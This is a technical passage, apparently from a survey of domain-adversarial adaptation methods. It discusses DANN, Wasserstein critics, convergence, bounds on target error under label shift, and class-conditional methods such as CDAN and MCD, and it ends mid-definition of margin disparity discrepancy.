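ADDA is far ahead of gradient reversal between MNIST and USPS, but its lead from SVHN to MNIST is less convincing. The 73.9% for gradient reversal comes from Ganin and colleagues' paper, where the source-only network scored 54.9%, compared with 60.1% for ADDA's source-only network. Gradient reversal improved on its source-only network by 19.0 percentage points, and ADDA by 15.9.

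The domain confusion results suggest that a stronger gradient is not enough to improve results. At D = 0.001, this loss gives a target feature a gradient of 0.75, about 500 times that of gradient reversal, yet it did worse on two of the three tasks. ADDA changes both the loss and the encoders, so the table does not show which change produced the gain.

Tzeng and colleagues also tried a harder shift, from colour photographs of 19 kinds of household object to depth-sensor images of the same kinds. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but it fell on pillows and nightstands, and three classes that the source network never recognised stayed at zero. The source network had labelled most depth images as pillows, which helped its accuracy on that class, so some of the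 fall for pillows came from losing this bias.

### Wasserstein critics

Another reply to saturation replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2, with a distance that keeps growing as the domains move apart. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the source features to turn their distribution into that of the target. An equivalent definition is

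W(S, T) = sup_c [average of c(f) over the source − average of c(f) over the target],

where c ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A network that approximates the best c is a *critic*. It outputs an unbounded score, with no sigmoid and no interpretation as a probability.

The distance between the normal distributions N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) is 2, and the distance between N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1) is 8. The best critic for both pairs is c(f) = −f, which has a slope of −1 everywhere. In the second pair, a source feature at the source mean therefore still receives a gradient of size 1, whereas the ideal discriminator would give it a gradient of about 10⁻¹³.

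Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to features in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. To keep the critic's slope close to 1, they add a penalty of (slope − 1)² at source features, at target features and at random points on the lines between them. They update the critic five times for each update of the feature extractor, which makes training slower than DANN. The extra updates don't weaken the training signal because a critic, unlike a discriminator, gives useful gradients when trained close to its optimum.

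Shen and colleagues designed a synthetic test, with 2,000 points per domain, to make the gradient vanish. DANN's discriminator separated the domains almost perfectly, its loss fell to nearly zero, and adaptation failed. The critic-based method classified the target points well. The test shows how a vanishing gradient can make adaptation fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

The critic also did better than DANN on real data. On the twelve pairings of Amazon product types, average accuracy was 77.8% without adaptation, 80.7% with DANN and 82.4% with the critic. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs with ten classes, the averages were 85.4%, 87.7% and 92.7%. But methods with no adversary came close. Matching the covariances of the two sets of features gave 82.2% on the reviews, and matching their averages after a nonlinear transformation gave 92.0% on the photographs. Neither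 method trains a discriminator that could saturate, and both need less computation.

DANN gained 2.9 points on the reviews in Shen and colleagues' study, but only 0.2 in Ganin and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different networks and chose settings differently. Shen and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best result for each method, which normally requires target labels. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation, which selects settings without target labels.

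The Wasserstein distance has its own weakness because it depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by ten also divides the distance by ten, without making the domains harder to tell apart. Shen and colleagues' bound on target error accounts for this with the term 2KW, where W is the distance and K is the steepest slope of the label classifier. If the features are a tenth as large, the classifier needs a slope ten times as steep to produce the same outputs, so the term stays the same. The training loss includes W but not K, so label learning and ordinary limits on the weights have to keep the features from shrinking.

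### Unstable training

Even with useful gradients, DANN may not settle at a saddle point. Ganin and colleagues state that their updates converge to one, but Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) show in *Domain Adversarial Training* that the updates can fail to converge if the learning rate is too high. Their paper treats training as a game among the label classifier, the feature extractor and the discriminator, each with its own loss. It defines a solution as a *local Nash equilibrium*, where no network can lower its loss by making a small change to its own weights.

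A game with two weights shows the problem. Let u belong to the feature extractor and v to the discriminator, and let

E = 0.05u² + uv − 0.05v²,

which u minimises and v maximises. The equilibrium is at u = v = 0. Each step of simultaneous gradient descent and ascent multiplies the squared distance from it by (1 − 0.1μ)² + μ². At μ = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, and the weights spiral slowly inwards. At μ = 0.5 it is 1.15, and they spiral outwards. With infinitely small steps the weights would always reach the equilibrium, so the instability comes from the size of the steps.

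Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with Runge-Kutta methods, which solve differential equations accurately. A simple second-order version takes a trial step, computes the gradients again at the new point and moves along the average of the two gradients. In the example above, this lowers the factor at μ = 0.5 from 1.15 to 0.91, so the weights converge.

In experiments with existing adversarial methods, the new optimisers improved results by up to 3.5% and needed less than half as many training iterations. Each iteration computes the gradients at least twice, so the saving in computation is smaller. Several earlier optimisers designed for games did no better than plain gradient descent. The convergence proof assumes that training starts near an equilibrium and that each step uses all the data, but the new optimisers still helped with ordinary small batches.

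A year earlier, *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had changed the discriminator itself. Its discriminator has the same structure as the label classifier and produces one domain score per class. Training uses only the score for the class that the label classifier predicts. For example, if the label classifier predicts that an image is a 4, the discriminator's score for 4s measures how source-like the image is. DANN corresponds to the special case in which the predicted class never changes. The framework also allows other *f-divergences*, which measure the difference between distributions, in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

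With the Jensen-Shannon divergence unchanged, the new discriminator raised average accuracy from 93.3% to 96.6% between the MNIST and USPS digit datasets, from 76.3% to 80.0% on the Amazon reviews and from 82.2% to 88.8% on Office-31. On Office-Home, which has 15,500 images in four styles such as clip art and product photographs, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 66.8%. The improvement was statistically significant on every dataset except the digits. DANN's score on the reviews is the same as in Ganin and colleagues' paper, so differences in training set-up may account for part of the gain there.

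Switching to the *Pearson χ² divergence*, the average over the target of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, changed accuracy much less, by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. The features aligned faster, almost within the first pass through the data. One possible reason is that in the Jensen-Shannon version, the gradient for a source feature contains the factor 1 − D, which vanishes when the discriminator is certain, while in the χ² version that factor is always 1. For a target feature, the factor in the χ² version is p_S/p_T at the optimum, which still vanishes where there are no source features, so the χ² version fixes the vanishing gradient only for source features.

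In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani and colleagues (2022) searched for weights at which the label loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. This made adversarial training more stable and improved target accuracy. Applying the same search to the adversarial loss reduced target accuracy, so a general-purpose smoothing method should not be applied to both losses in the same way.

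*Environment label smoothing*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the discriminator less confident by softening its domain labels. For example, the training label for source images might be 0.9 instead of 1, and the label for target images 0.1 instead of 0. The best output is then

D*(x) = (0.9 p_S(x) + 0.1 p_T(x)) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The discriminator's weights no longer need to grow without limit when the domains are separable. Zhang and colleagues report more stable training and better accuracy, particularly when some of the domain labels are wrong. Smoothing does not fully cure saturation, though. If the feature extractor reverses the gradient of the smoothed loss, a source feature receives a push proportional to 0.9 − D, which is zero once the discriminator reaches 0.9.

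The more recent *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* replaces the label loss in adversarial training with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. This loss needs no labels, so it can also train the features on target images. The method then freezes the feature extractor and trains a label classifier on source images, so the features no longer change while the label classifier trains.

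The experiments used both pretrained and randomly initialized networks, and the results given here are for random initialization. On Office-31, the method was more accurate than DANN on the four hardest pairings, for example 13.0% against 9.6% from webcam to Amazon. It was much less accurate on the two easy pairings, for example 44.6% against 63.4% from SLR to webcam. On Office-Home, the version built on the same type of network as DANN was less accurate than training on source labels alone in all six pairings.

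The low accuracies also show that adversarial methods depend heavily on good starting features. DANN reached 16.4% from Amazon to webcam starting from random weights. Acuna and colleagues list 82.0% for DANN on the same pairing with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That network scored 68.4% before any adaptation, so pretraining contributed far more to the final accuracy than the discriminator.

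## Why matching feature distributions can leave labels wrong

Domain-adversarial training lowers the error on source images and the difference between source and target features, both of which a developer can measure without target labels. Low values of both lead to a low target error only if a single classifier can label both domains correctly from the same features, and checking that requires target labels.

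### A bound on target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on target error for two-class problems. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the source and target errors of a classifier h, and let ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) be the probabilities that classifiers h and h′ disagree on an input. The *joint error* of a classifier is its source error plus its target error. Let h* be the classifier in the class H with the lowest joint error, and let λ* be that lowest value. (The star distinguishes it from λ, the weight of the adversarial term in DANN.)

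The bound uses a divergence based on disagreements:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup_{h, h′ ∈ H} |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|.

This is the H-divergence for the class HΔH, in which each function outputs 1 wherever a given pair of classifiers in H disagrees. For example, if H contains the classifiers that split a line at one point, two of them may disagree on the interval between their split points. A discriminator that estimates this divergence has to be able to represent such regions.

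The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification errors. If h labels an input wrongly, then either h* also labels it wrongly or the two disagree. The bound follows in three steps:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T), by the definition of the divergence.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because two classifiers can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong.

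Putting them together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ*.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the source is N(−1, 1), the target is N(1, 1), H is the set of all single cuts, and the correct label in both domains is 1 exactly when x > 0. A cut at zero makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ* is 0. But half the divergence is 0.68, so the bound only guarantees that this cut's target error is at most 68%.

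### The unobserved term

Training DANN lowers the first term of the bound through the label loss and an approximation of the second through the adversarial loss. Ben-David and colleagues treat the third term, λ*, as a fixed property of the two domains and the class H, and consider adaptation mainly relevant when it is small. In a neural network, however, the label classifier works on learned features, so λ* can change when the feature extractor does.

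Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, compared the bound for a whole network with the bound for one fixed feature extractor. Fixing the features leaves only a subset of the classifiers the network can represent. The divergence is a maximum over the available classifiers and the lowest joint error, λ*, is a minimum over them, so fixing the features cannot increase the divergence or reduce λ*. From one training step to the next, λ* may rise or fall, and neither of DANN's losses measures the change.

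In an extreme case, a feature extractor gives every image the same features. Zhao and colleagues point out that this aligns any two domains perfectly under any distance, but makes classification impossible. DANN's label loss rules this out because the source error would also be high, but the loss only preserves what the classifier needs on the source. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adversarial training suits problems where some representation keeps the label information and discards the differences between domains. Where no such representation exists, alignment can reduce the divergence while increasing λ*.

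### Two intervals with reversed labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which low source error and perfect alignment guarantee high target error. Source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 if x > −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with label 1 if x < 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is correct on every input in both domains, so λ* = 0.

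Now let the feature extractor be

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

Both domains become uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and no discriminator can do better than guessing. But a source input has label 1 when its feature is above 1/2, and a target input has label 1 when its feature is below 1/2. The source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75, for instance, share the feature 0.75 and have opposite labels. Whatever label a classifier gives to a feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier h on these features

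ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

A classifier that learns the source perfectly is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds, but its terms are now 0, 0 and 1, so it only guarantees that the error is at most 100%, which is true of any classifier.

A feature extractor that keeps x + 1 for the source but uses 2 − x for the target would have solved the problem. Both domains are still uniform from 0 to 1, and label 1 corresponds to features above 1/2 in both. The two extractors have the same source error and divergence, so DANN's objective does not favor the correct one.

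### Two features that fit the source equally well

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the feature extractor only selects one of two coordinates. Inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Source points are uniformly distributed over the upper left and lower right quadrants, where the coordinates have opposite signs. Target points are uniformly distributed over the lower left and upper right quadrants, where the signs agree. In both domains, the label is 1 exactly when x₂ > 0.

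Each coordinate on its own is uniform from −1 to 1 in both domains, so either choice aligns them perfectly. Either choice also allows a source error of zero:

- With x₂ as the feature, the classifier answers 1 when x₂ > 0. It is right on every source point and every target point.
- With x₁ as the feature, the classifier must answer 1 when x₁ < 0, because source points with a negative x₁ have a positive x₂. On the target, a negative x₁ means a negative x₂, so the classifier is always wrong.

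(The printed example swaps the indices at one point and uses the same threshold for both coordinates, which would make the classifier based on x₁ wrong on every source point.)

No other method can do better with the same data. If the label depended on whether x₁ < 0 instead of x₂ > 0, the labelled source points and the unlabelled target points would look the same, but every target label would be reversed. A method with a target error of 10% under one rule has an error of 90% under the other. This happens even though the example satisfies covariate shift and a perfect aligned feature exists.

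The example also shows what goes wrong when features are *non-invertible*, meaning that different inputs can have the same features. The probability of a label given a feature z is an average over all inputs with that feature, weighted by how common each input is:

p_T(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p_T(x) dx / ∫ p_T(x) dx,

where both integrals run over the inputs whose feature is z. The source version has p_S(x) in place of p_T(x). Even when p(y|x) is the same in both domains, the weights can differ. Every source point with x₁ = 0.3 has label 0, for example, while every target point with x₁ = 0.3 has label 1.

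Invertible features would avoid this problem, but an ideal discriminator could then separate the domains as well as it could from the raw inputs. To align two domains that do not overlap, the extractor has to give some source and target inputs the same features, and the labels transfer correctly only if inputs that share features belong to the same class.

Johansson and colleagues derived another bound on target error that accounts for this problem. It adds three terms. The first is the source error, reweighted to resemble the target, and the second measures how much of the target lies where source features are rare. The third, the *excess target information loss*, is the extra target error that arises because the same feature can imply different labels in the two domains. If the extractor uses x₁, the first two terms are 0 and the third is 1. A developer can estimate the first two without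 target labels, but not the third. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that training the network to reconstruct its inputs from the features would reduce the information loss, and they suggest doing so.

### Alignment when class proportions differ

In both examples, half of each domain has label 1. If the class proportions differ between the domains, perfect alignment causes errors even when the feature extractor matches the classes as well as possible.

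Suppose that 50% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them answers "positive" equally often in both. Let q be that share. The source error is at least |q − 0.5|, because the classifier gives too many or too few positive answers by that amount, and the target error is at least |q − 0.9|. Therefore

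ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier with no source errors has q = 0.5 and mislabels at least 40% of the target. By the same argument, for any number of classes, the source and target error rates under perfect alignment sum to at least ½ Σ_y |p_S(y) − p_T(y)|.

Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. Let JSD_labels be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and JSD_features the divergence between their features. If JSD_labels is at least as large as JSD_features, then

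ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (√JSD_labels − √JSD_features)².

The proof combines three facts. A classifier's answers cannot differ more between the domains than the features it uses. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality. And within one domain, the square root of the divergence between the true and predicted class proportions is at most the square root of the error. Together they give

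√JSD_labels ≤ √JSD_features + √ε_S(h) + √ε_T(h),

and the lower bound follows because (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b).

The logarithms have base 2, so the divergence lies between 0 and 1. Dividing a value in nats by ln 2 converts it to this scale. If one domain has 50% positives and the other has 90%, the label divergence is 0.147. Under perfect alignment, the general bound then guarantees only that the two errors sum to at least 0.073, while the direct argument gives at least 0.4. For the two intervals, the general bound is zero although the errors always sum to 1, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The bound accounts only for harm from different class proportions.

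The bound shows that error-free classification requires the feature distributions to differ between domains at least as much as the label distributions do. Zhao and colleagues extended it to models with separate feature extractors for source and target, so it also applies to ADDA, which uses a second encoder. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any number of classes and to discriminators that also receive the class predictions. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) uses the bound to argue for aligning features separately within each condition, but notes that this analysis alone does not guarantee a lower target error.

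### Digit experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ somewhat. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations, then gradually declined while source training accuracy kept rising. They also removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS dataset. In a more extreme version, they kept only 0s and 1s in both datasets and removed 70% of the source 0s. Averaged over five runs, both tests showed the same pattern more strongly than the original datasets did.

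A decline late in training does not by itself show that label shift is the cause. Ganin and colleagues saw one on Office-31, and it got worse when they switched the discriminator off. Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the class proportions and then corrected for them. On the standard tasks between MNIST and USPS, average accuracy was 77.2% without adaptation and 93.2% with DANN. When they kept only 30% of the source examples of the digits 0 to 4, accuracy was 75.7% without adaptation and 83.2% with DANN. Weighting the adversarial loss by the true class proportions raised accuracy to 94.4%, while weighting only the label loss gave 84.5%. Most of DANN's drop therefore came from aligning features without regard to class proportions.

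These figures are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, and a developer would need target labels to identify that point. They also suggest that alignment was still incomplete then. If all ten digits were equally common before 70% of the first five were removed from the source, each of those five makes up 4.6% of the remaining source data and each of the others 15.4%. Under perfect alignment, the source and target errors would then sum to at least 0.27. DANN's target error was 0.17, so unless its source error was about 0.10 or more, the features still differed between the domains. Accuracy fell with further training, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues explain by alignment moving the features of classes that are more common in the target than in the source onto those of classes that are less common.

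Johansson and colleagues tested DANN on a shift that needs no adaptation, from MNIST to MNIST with some digits missing. Every target image resembled labelled source images, yet DANN's accuracy fell steadily as they removed more digits. If three digits are missing, a classifier with fully aligned features and no source errors must label about 30% of target images as one of the missing digits. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped while few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on source labels alone.

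They then froze DANN's features and trained a new label classifier on target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features still contained the information needed to separate the target classes. But the test does not show that λ* was small. In the two-interval example, a new classifier trained on target labels would be perfect, because it could reverse the source rule.

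### Flexible feature extractors and disjoint supports

Most pairs of image datasets, like MNIST and MNIST-M, barely overlap in pixel space. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that matching feature distributions is then a weak constraint if the feature extractor is flexible enough. An extractor that can represent any function can treat source and target images completely differently, because no image belongs to both domains.

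When two classes are equally common in the source and the target, a feature extractor can allow perfect source accuracy by mapping source positives to 1 and source negatives to 0. The target features then match the source distribution perfectly if the extractor maps any half of the target images to 1 and the rest to 0. If that half consists of the images that are actually negative, the classifier gets every target label wrong.

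With ten equally common digits, the extractor could match the target classes to the source classes in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, only one of which is correct. It could also group the target examples by something unrelated to their digits. *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves more generally that, when the domains are disjoint, any wrong matching of labels can result from a perfect matching of features.

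Shu and colleagues also show that restricting the network to aligned features need not tighten Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Suppose two aligned networks agree on every source image but disagree on every target image, where one is always right and the other always wrong. Then d_HΔH over the set of all aligned networks is 2, its maximum. Fixing an aligned extractor instead makes d_HΔH zero, but λ* is unknown and may be as high as 1.

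They tested the effect of flexibility by applying DANN's discriminator at different depths of a network trained on MNIST and adapted to SVHN. When the discriminator receives features from a deeper layer, more of the network can be used to align them. The table gives accuracies in percent and lower bounds, in nats, on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is at most 0.69.

| Layers before the output | Divergence, at least | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
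|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6 | 35.0 |

Training was unstable at the two layers missing from the table. One layer before the output, the measured divergence was almost zero and source accuracy was 98.6%, but target accuracy was 25 points below the best result. The evidence is weakened by Shu and colleagues' use of logistic regression to estimate the divergence. It can miss non-linear differences, so the domains may still have differed in the deep layers. Dropout and random noise, applied six and five layers before the output, may also account for part of the drop in divergence there. Even so, a developer who chose the layer with the lowest measured divergence would have got some of the worst target accuracy.

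### Why training often finds the right match

The proofs show that alignment can fail, but not how often training ends in a bad solution. Shu and colleagues note that their argument assumes a model with unlimited flexibility and exact optimisation. They think adversarial training succeeds in practice because convolutional networks and gradient descent are limited, and they say that developing a theory of this is an open problem.

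The digit results support them. If training matched the ten classes at random, it would match one correctly on average, giving an accuracy of about 10%. Ganin and colleagues' DANN reached 77% on MNIST-M. Shu and colleagues' own version of DANN gave the accuracies below, in percent, on images normalised to remove differences in brightness and contrast. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs, and CIFAR and STL contain photographs of animals and vehicles.

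| Source and target | Source labels only | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 59.9 | 94.6 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 86.2 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR to STL | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| STL to CIFAR | 62.6 | 62.7 |

DANN clearly improved accuracy on three tasks and changed it little on three others. Adapting from SVHN to MNIST lowered accuracy by 14 points, even though the network initially classified 82% of the target examples correctly. SVHN contains more low digits than MNIST, so label shift may explain part of the drop.

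One likely reason for the successes is that many target images start near the right class. The MNIST network classifies more than half of MNIST-M correctly before adaptation, so many coloured 4s have features close to those of plain 4s. Gradient descent changes the features in small steps, and the smallest change that aligns a coloured 4 with the source often moves it towards the plain 4s. ADDA relies on the same effect when it initialises the target encoder with the source encoder's weights. The effect should be weaker when the shift is large, because fewer target images start near the right class.

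A preference for simple functions may also help, but only if the real relationship between the domains is simple in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' example with two intervals, the function 1.5 − |x − 0.5| aligns the domains with the correct labels and has one bend. A continuous version of their harmful extractor must rise, fall and rise again, which takes two bends, so a small network might find the correct solution first. If the target labels were swapped, with label 1 above 3/2, the inputs would be unchanged, but the simpler function would reverse every target label and the function with two bends would be correct.

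### Assumptions that make the match correct

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes domain adaptation as ill-posed without further assumptions about how the domains are related. The easiest case is covariate shift where the source covers the whole support of the target. Johansson and colleagues observe that reweighting the source data is then enough, and alignment is unnecessary.

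When two domains do not overlap in pixel space, the assumptions have to be about the features. Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the two domains' correct labelling rules in feature space. If that difference, the source error and the divergence are all small, the target error is small too. In their example with two intervals, the difference is 1.

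Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume *generalized label shift*, which means that the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, while the class proportions may differ. A classifier's source and target errors then sum to at most twice its source error on its worst class. They also show that alignment corrected for class proportions produces generalized label shift if the feature space splits into one region per class, with each region containing all of that class's features from both domains. This condition already implies that some classifier is perfect on both domains, so it assumes that λ* can be zero and doesn't show how to achieve this. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) requires the classes to form separate clusters only in the source, but assumes that its method maps each source class to the right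 target class.

Some assumptions are strong enough to determine the target labels from unlabelled data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes that the same function of x relates each class's source distribution to its target distribution. No class distribution may be a weighted sum of the others, and every class must occur in the target. The two domains must also have the same support, which excludes pairs such as MNIST and MNIST-M in pixel space. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled source domains to learn how the class distributions tend to change, which is impossible with only one. It assumes that, after a suitable transformation, the distributions in one domain are weighted combinations of those in the others.

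Shu and colleagues assume that inputs form clusters and that all inputs in a cluster belong to the same class (the *cluster assumption*). Their method, VADA, adds two penalties to adversarial training. One penalizes uncertain predictions on target images, and the other penalizes predictions that change when an image changes slightly. Together they push the boundaries between classes away from dense regions of target data. VADA raised accuracy over DANN from 60.6% to 73.3% when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, and from 68.3% to 94.5% in the reverse direction. A second stage, DIRT-T, drops the source data and refines the classifier on target data alone, which raised accuracy to 76.5% and 99.4%, respectively.

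On one task, recognising people's movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals, the settings chosen for VADA turned off the adversarial term. Accuracy in a new room still rose from 35.7% to 53.0%, compared with 38.0% for DANN, so VADA's gain on this task did not come from aligning feature distributions.

The cluster assumption rules out solutions that split a target class between several labels, but it does not determine which label each cluster gets. A classifier that labels every 1 in the target data as a 7 and every 7 as a 1 splits neither cluster and can be confident about every image. Shu and colleagues chose their settings using 1,000 labelled target images for each task, which would have exposed such a swap.

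Far fewer labels would be enough to detect a large failure. With 100 randomly chosen target images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, and swapping two of ten equally common digits mislabels 20% of the images. Target labels can also go into training. Ben-David and colleagues analysed classifiers that minimise a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. This average differs from the target error by at most

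(1 − α)(½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ*),

so giving more weight to target labels reduces the harm that a large λ* can do. With only a few labels, however, the target error is itself a noisy estimate, and a large α makes overfitting to those labels more likely.

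## Discriminators that use class predictions

DANN's discriminator receives features without any information about classes, so its loss is the same whether target 4s have moved onto source 4s or onto equally many source 9s. Several later methods are designed to prevent such mismatches. Target labels are unavailable, so most of these methods use the label classifier's predictions instead.

### CDAN and the outer product

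Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, introduced the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN). Its discriminator receives the outer product f ⊗ g of the feature vector f and the vector of class probabilities g, which contains every feature multiplied by every probability. For f = (2, 1) and g = (0.9, 0.1),

f ⊗ g = (0.9 × 2, 0.9 × 1, 0.1 × 2, 0.1 × 1) = (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1).

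The first two numbers belong to class 1 and the last two to class 2. With g = (0.1, 0.9), the same features would give (0.2, 0.1, 1.8, 0.9), and the discriminator would multiply the large values by different weights. This is close to having a separate discriminator for each predicted class.

A simpler option is to join the two vectors into (2, 1, 0.9, 0.1), but a linear discriminator then applies the same weights to the features whatever the predicted class. Long and colleagues found that joining the vectors did not work well on two Office-31 tasks.

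The outer product can get very long, with 16,640 entries for 256 features and 65 classes. When it would have more than 4,096 entries, CDAN instead multiplies f and g by fixed random matrices, which bring them to the same length, and then multiplies the results element by element. This preserves inner products on average, but accuracy on Office-31 fell from 87.7% with the full product to 87.0% and 86.4% with the two random versions.

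The variant CDAN+E gives more weight to confident examples in the discriminator's loss. The weight is

w = 1 + exp(−H(g)), where H(g) = −Σ_k g_k log g_k

is the entropy of the prediction. For (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.33 and the weight is 1.72. A completely certain prediction has weight 2, and an even split over ten classes has weight 1.1, so no example ever counts twice as much as another. In Long and colleagues' experiments, exp(−H) was near 1 for correct predictions and much lower for wrong ones. But a confident mistake still gets almost the full weight.

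Like DANN, CDAN can match target features to source features of the wrong class. The same label classifier computes g from f in both domains, so if the features have the same distribution in both, the outer products do too. In Zhao and colleagues' example with two intervals, the aligned features have opposite labels, and CDAN's discriminator can do no better than chance even though every target prediction is wrong. An ideal discriminator gains nothing from the outer product, because it is computed from f and summing its class blocks gives back f.

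CDAN can therefore help only by changing what a real discriminator learns during training. It makes differences between source and target images within a predicted class easier to find, so target images the classifier labels as 4s move towards source 4s. This is useful if most of them are 4s.

### Maximum classifier discrepancy

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) replaced the domain discriminator with a second label classifier. Both classifiers use the same features but start from different random weights. Both fit the source labels, so they agree where there are source data but may disagree elsewhere. A target image on which they disagree probably lies outside the source support.

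For K classes and predictions g₁ and g₂, the disagreement is

d(g₁, g₂) = (1/K) Σ_k |g₁ₖ − g₂ₖ|.

If one classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.2, 0.8), it is 0.7. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both classifiers on labelled source images.
2. Freeze the feature extractor. Train the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images while still classifying source images correctly.
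3. Freeze the classifiers. Train the feature extractor to reduce their disagreement on target images, with two to four updates per batch.

If both classifiers are nearly perfect on the source, their largest possible disagreement on the target is about half of d_HΔH, the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The second step estimates this quantity and the third reduces it.

The method, usually called MCD, requires target features to lie where there are source features, but it doesn't require the same proportions. If the target contains only 4s, their features can all lie with those of the source 4s without penalty, whereas DANN would spread them over the other digits. However, if target 1s have moved onto source 7s, both classifiers label them 7s, so the disagreement is zero. *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) objects that MCD considers only classifiers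 that fit the source, and that the correct target classifier may not be among them when the shift is very large.

MCD reached 96.2% accuracy when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, compared with 71.1% for DANN and 67.1% without adaptation. Saito and colleagues also tested it on VisDA-2017, which has 12 classes, with 152,397 renderings of 3D models as the source and 55,388 photographs as the target. With a ResNet-101, a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy was 52.4% without adaptation, 57.4% with DANN and 71.9% with MCD. DANN reduced accuracy on plants from 81.0% to 51.9%, while MCD raised it to 88.6%.

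MCD can also harm individual classes. In one experiment, a network learned to label every pixel in video-game street scenes and was then adapted to real photographs. With a VGG-16 network, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 24.9% to 28.8%, but for people it fell from 52.1% to 25.2%.

### Margin disparity discrepancy

The divergence d_HΔH is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, and neither classifier in the pair has to resemble the one in use. In *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) fix one of the pair to be the current label classifier and search only for the other. They also take into account how decisively the two classifiers agree.

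Let s(x, y) be the score that the label classifier gives to class y before the scores become probabilities. Its *margin* at y is

m_s(x, y) = ½ [s(x, y) − max_{y′ ≠ y} s(x, y′)].

If a classifier gives an image a score of 5 for the digit 4, 3 for the digit 9 and less for every other digit, the margin is 1 for the label 4 and −1 for the label 9. The *margin loss* Φ_ρ(m) is 1 for m ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at m = ρ, and stays at 0 for larger m. With ρ = 2, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.5.

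Let h_s(x) be the class that the label classifier predicts, and let s′ be an auxiliary classifier. The disparity between them on a domain D is the auxiliary classifier's average margin loss when we treat the predictions h_s(x) as the true labels:

disp_D(s′, s) = average over D of Φ_ρ(m_{s′}(x, h_s(x))).

The *margin disparity discrepancy* (MDD) is then

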